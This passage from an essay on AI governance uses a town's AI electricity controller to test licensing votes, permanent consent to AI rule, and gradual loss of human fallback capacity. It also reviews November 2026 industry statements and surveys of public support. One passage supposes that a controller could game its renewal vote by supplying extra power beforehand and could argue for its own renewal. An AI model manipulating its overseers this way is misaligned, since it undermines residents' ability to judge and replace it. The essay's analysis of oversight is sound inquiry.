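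Somebody still has to sign the licence, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority. They suggest a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives who must sign jointly. Under the last option, the town would again rely on its nine stewards and face all the problems of choosing them.

The formula that protects the town from one rich household also weakens the town's minority, because it favors the side with more contributors. If the 82 other households each give one unit to keep the controller running on plan B, their strength is 82², or 6,724. The 18 medical households would have to give almost 21 units each to match it, compared with about 4.6 units each if the town simply added up the contributions.

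Opposing the agent could also be expensive. Under the proposal's settlement rules, if the agent wins approval, both supporters' and opponents' contributions go towards running and overseeing it. (The proof of the main theorem seems to assume instead that opponents whose money made no difference get it back.) The operator posts a bond to compensate people if a review confirms that the agent harmed them, but only those who had paid to halt it can receive compensation. An operator that kept within its licence would owe no more than the bond, which could be too little compensation for someone whose relative died in a power cut.

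Chandra and colleagues limit their design to agents whose harm is reversible and whose impact depends on how much computing they do. They rate municipal and grid allocation a strong fit on both counts. That rating is too high for this town, because a power cut can kill and a small program can switch off a whole neighbourhood. The design also relies on a trusted body to judge whether the agent has caused harm. This suits a grid fairly well, since meters record who lost power and for how long. The theorem about which votes succeed assumes that people know one another's preferences, and nobody has tested the mechanism with real residents.

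The paper describes its central unsolved problem as the risk that an AI agent could influence the people who vote on it. A grid controller might learn that its licence is more likely to be renewed if it supplies extra power in the month before the vote and cuts back afterwards. The paper suggests basing penalties on verified outcomes instead of opinion. Similarly, the town could show residents their hours of power for the whole licence period before they vote. That would make a generous final month less persuasive, but it wouldn't stop a controller that also answers residents' questions from arguing for its own renewal.

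## Can people consent to give up control for good?

The case for stewards, licences and recall votes depends on residents wanting to keep the ability to stop the controller. Suppose instead that, after a fair campaign, 90 of the town's 100 households vote to let an AI system ration electricity permanently, with no recall, because they are tired of arguing about every shortage. That majority passes almost any threshold for collective consent. But people can normally withdraw consent, and these households are trying to bind everyone who later changes their mind.

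### Why the vote might be void

John Stuart Mill considered the individual version of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should usually let people make their own choices, even bad ones, but should not enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery. In his view, freedom does not include being "free not to be free". He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of their liberty, and someone who sells themselves into slavery gives up all further use of it.

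A town that gives up control of its electricity keeps its other freedoms, so the argument is weaker against a permanent grid controller than against a permanent government. People also make some irreversible choices that nobody calls void, such as giving a kidney to a sibling, though the donor doesn't have to obey anyone afterwards. The town's vote is worse than Mill's case in one respect, because the 90 households that voted yes also bind the ten that voted no, whereas a person who sells himself into slavery binds only himself.

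Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people cannot give away its sovereignty, the power to make its own laws. It can appoint officials to carry out those laws and later dismiss the officials, but a people that simply promises to obey is no longer a people. On this view, the town could employ an AI controller for a century if it kept the right to dismiss it. Few people now accept Rousseau's full idea of self-rule, which also ruled out elected representatives, but a more modest version still seems right. The vote has authority only because residents are entitled to decide how their grid is run, so it is a poor reason for ignoring what they decide later.

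Rousseau added that even a man who could give himself away could not give away his children. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to estimate that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and suggested that every constitution should expire after that. The town's population could change faster. If newcomers replace 5 per cent of households each year, fewer than half the households will be ones that voted yes after 12 years. James Madison replied to Jefferson that later generations also inherit the benefits of earlier decisions, and that laws which kept expiring would make property insecure. His objections are a good reason to let laws continue by default, but not to stop later generations from repealing them.

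The last argument is about mistakes. Suppose residents see a 95 per cent chance that the controller will give the average household one more hour of power per shortage than the old system, and a 5 per cent chance that it will give four fewer. Over 20 shortages, the expected gain from a permanent controller is:

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 80 = 15 hours

If residents can return to the old system after two bad shortages, it is:

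0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 8 = 18.6 hours

Residents therefore lose 3.6 hours by giving up recall. Doing so could still be worthwhile if they were likely to dismiss a good controller in a panic. Dismissing one halfway through would lose them ten hours, so permanence would be better only if they expected to make that mistake with more than 38 per cent of good controllers.

The calculation probably understates the value of recall, because nobody knows how bad a mistake could be. On 29 November 2026, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that no known method ensures an AI model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

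### Do constitutions and central banks already do this?

Supporters of the vote could reply that majorities often bind their successors. Constitutions prevent ordinary majorities from changing some laws, and independent central banks set interest rates without asking voters, who might prefer cheap loans now and regret the inflation later. A guarantee that can always be withdrawn may also protect a minority less. If 51 households can repeal the six-hour guarantee for medical equipment, it lasts only as long as the other 82 remain sympathetic.

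The precedents are real, but people can still undo them.

| Arrangement | How people could change it |
|---|---|
| Bank of England's control of interest rates | Parliament can repeal the law, and the Treasury can give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances |
| European Central Bank's control of interest rates | All member states can agree to amend the treaties, or a country can leave the EU |
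| United States Constitution | Congress and three-quarters of the states can amend it, as they did to end Prohibition after less than 14 years |
| German constitution's ban on abolishing democracy or human dignity | Germans can adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether the ban would still apply |

The German clause comes closest to being irrevocable, but it permanently limits whoever governs, whereas the town's vote would install a permanent controller. The town could set a limit without making the controller permanent by requiring 90 votes to repeal the six-hour guarantee and letting a simple majority dismiss the controller. Repeal would then need the support of at least eight medical households, even if all 82 other households voted for it. This would protect the minority better than a permanent controller would, since a permanent controller that settled on plan B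 would leave the medical households with one hour of power for good.

Some countries have tried to give a ruler power permanently. In 1660, under military pressure, the Danish estates gave their king hereditary rule, and a royal law of 1665, meant to last forever, made his power absolute. In March 1848, as thousands of people marched to the palace in Copenhagen, Frederick VII agreed to give up absolute power. Kings need soldiers, clerks and tax collectors who are willing to obey them. Hume thought that every government depends on opinion because the governed always have more force than their rulers. An AI controller that operates the switches itself depends on far fewer people, so a grant of permanent power to it might last in a way that no grant to a king could.

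### Good results and the right to rule

Lazar's work on algorithmic power suggests that even a permanent controller that never made a serious mistake might not be entitled to its power. Lazar separates three questions about power: what it is used for, how it is exercised, and who is entitled to hold it. Good results answer only the first. The philosopher David Estlund put the objection to rule by experts this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For Lazar, the losses under such a system include collective self-determination, people's ability to shape together the terms on which they live.

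A family in an unheated flat might reasonably care more about heat than about keeping control. If the present operator favours its friends' neighbourhoods, the family may have most reason to want a controller with no friends and no election to win. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued more generally that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. Running a grid is a good candidate for this kind of authority, because no household can balance supply and demand by itself.

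Impartiality doesn't settle which plan to choose, however, because a controller could pick either B or C without favouritism. Under Raz's test, a controller also loses its authority if it stops doing better than the alternative, so residents need some way to find that out and replace it. The argument gives people a reason to follow a reliable controller, but not to make one irremovable.

### Losing control without a vote

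A town could drift into permanent rule by an AI controller even if it would never vote for it. Suppose 12 people in the control room can run the power grid without the controller, and at least six are needed to do it safely. If the utility saves money by not replacing the 15 per cent who leave each year, fewer than six will remain after five years. The town's charter would still include the right to stop the controller, but using that right would cause a blackout.

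Staff can lose skills even when they stay in their jobs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Within months of its introduction, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth during procedures without AI fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop.

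To take back control, people need equipment as much as skill. When hackers cut off about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored power within hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. A utility that had removed its manual switches as an unnecessary expense could not have done that. If a controller coordinates thousands of home batteries and car chargers, the grid itself may also eventually change so much that people can't run it at its normal capacity without the controller.

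The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something like this on a larger scale. He worries that people will no longer understand the systems that run finance and politics and "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

This kind of irreversibility is a problem for consent because nobody asks residents to agree to it. Each cut to staff or equipment looks sensible, and none appears on a ballot as a decision to give up control. The town could count the cost of the fallback as part of the controller's price, and turn the staff's practice runs into a yearly public drill. If the drill fails, residents should regard their permission as having changed, even if the licence still reads the same.

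### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed sources for the employees' views but also cited public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said that people would want AI to take over decisions when lives or safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made those decisions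 less well.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro reports in Newsweek that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of automating tasks.

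Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that if curing cancer meant people would "lose all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". But he also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are, according to Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026).

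Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly opposed handing society over to AI. In a lecture a month earlier, OpenAI executive Dean Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take control (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, permanent AI rule is more likely to come about through gradual drift than through a vote.

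An electricity controller can fall on both sides of Amodei's line between completing a task and governing. Normally, it completes a task by matching supply to demand at the lowest cost. In a shortage, it has to choose between A, B and C, which is governing, even though the software and switches are the same. That choice is also life-critical for anyone on a ventilator, so it is the kind of decision Amodei wanted to hand over in February but called a terrible idea to hand over in November.

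Supporters of handing over more decisions often point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show the cars are safer. That argument works because everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but safety statistics can't settle whether an hour of power should go to 45 west households or 18 medical ones. If residents choose the plan and the guarantees, and can change both, the controller's remaining work is much closer to driving to an address somebody else has picked.

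Two proposals followed on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respected it.

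Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, but the first guardrail leaves "we" undefined. A utility might satisfy it if its own engineers could stop the AI controller, even if residents couldn't.

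### How many people would accept AI in place of officials?

Survey answers vary widely depending on the question. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* found substantial support among Americans under 40, while Pew Research Center (2025) found very little among adults of all ages. The table also includes results from YouGov (2026), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, and the ninth round of Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP).

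| Survey | People asked | Question, partly paraphrased | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39, autumn 2025 | Assuming AI keeps improving, would you back a plan to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most policy decisions? | 41% support, 49% oppose |
| Pew Research Center | 2,505 US adults, June 2025 | How much of a role should AI play in "making decisions about how to govern the country"? | 4% big, 23% small, 60% none |
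| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, spring 2026 | How much do you trust AI to "make unbiased decisions"? | 32% a great deal or a fair amount, 56% not much or not at all |
| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults, summer 2026 | Should AI make the final call, without human supervision, on priority for a medical procedure? | Under 10% would allow it |
| CIP | 1,103 people in 69 countries | How would you most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% by an AI deciding for them, 8.4% by a human deciding for them |

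Rasmussen asked people to compare an imagined, better AI with lawmakers, whom many of them distrust. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 55 per cent of the conservatives in the sample said yes, as did 28 per cent of the liberals. It quoted a political scientist, Robert Wyllie, who thought the result reflected dissatisfaction with human government more than faith in technology. The Rutgers question is closest to the town's problem because it is about rationing something people may need to survive.

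In CIP's survey, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, about ten times as many as wanted an AI to decide community matters for them. Even if AI decided more accurately than people, 65.8 per cent said, it should never set the rules everyone lives under. Like Lazar, many people apparently distinguish being good at deciding from being entitled to decide. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than have a longer meeting in person, which fits the distinction between governing and completing a task. The participants were mostly under 35 and all online, so the percentages don't describe the world's population.

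Small changes in wording may also affect people's answers. Agnew, CIP's research director, reported that 37 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than "government representatives", while CIP's *Democracy and AI* gave 58 per cent for "local elected representatives". None of the questions in the table mentions whether people could later take the power back, so even the 41 per cent in Rasmussen's poll did not agree to give it up for good.
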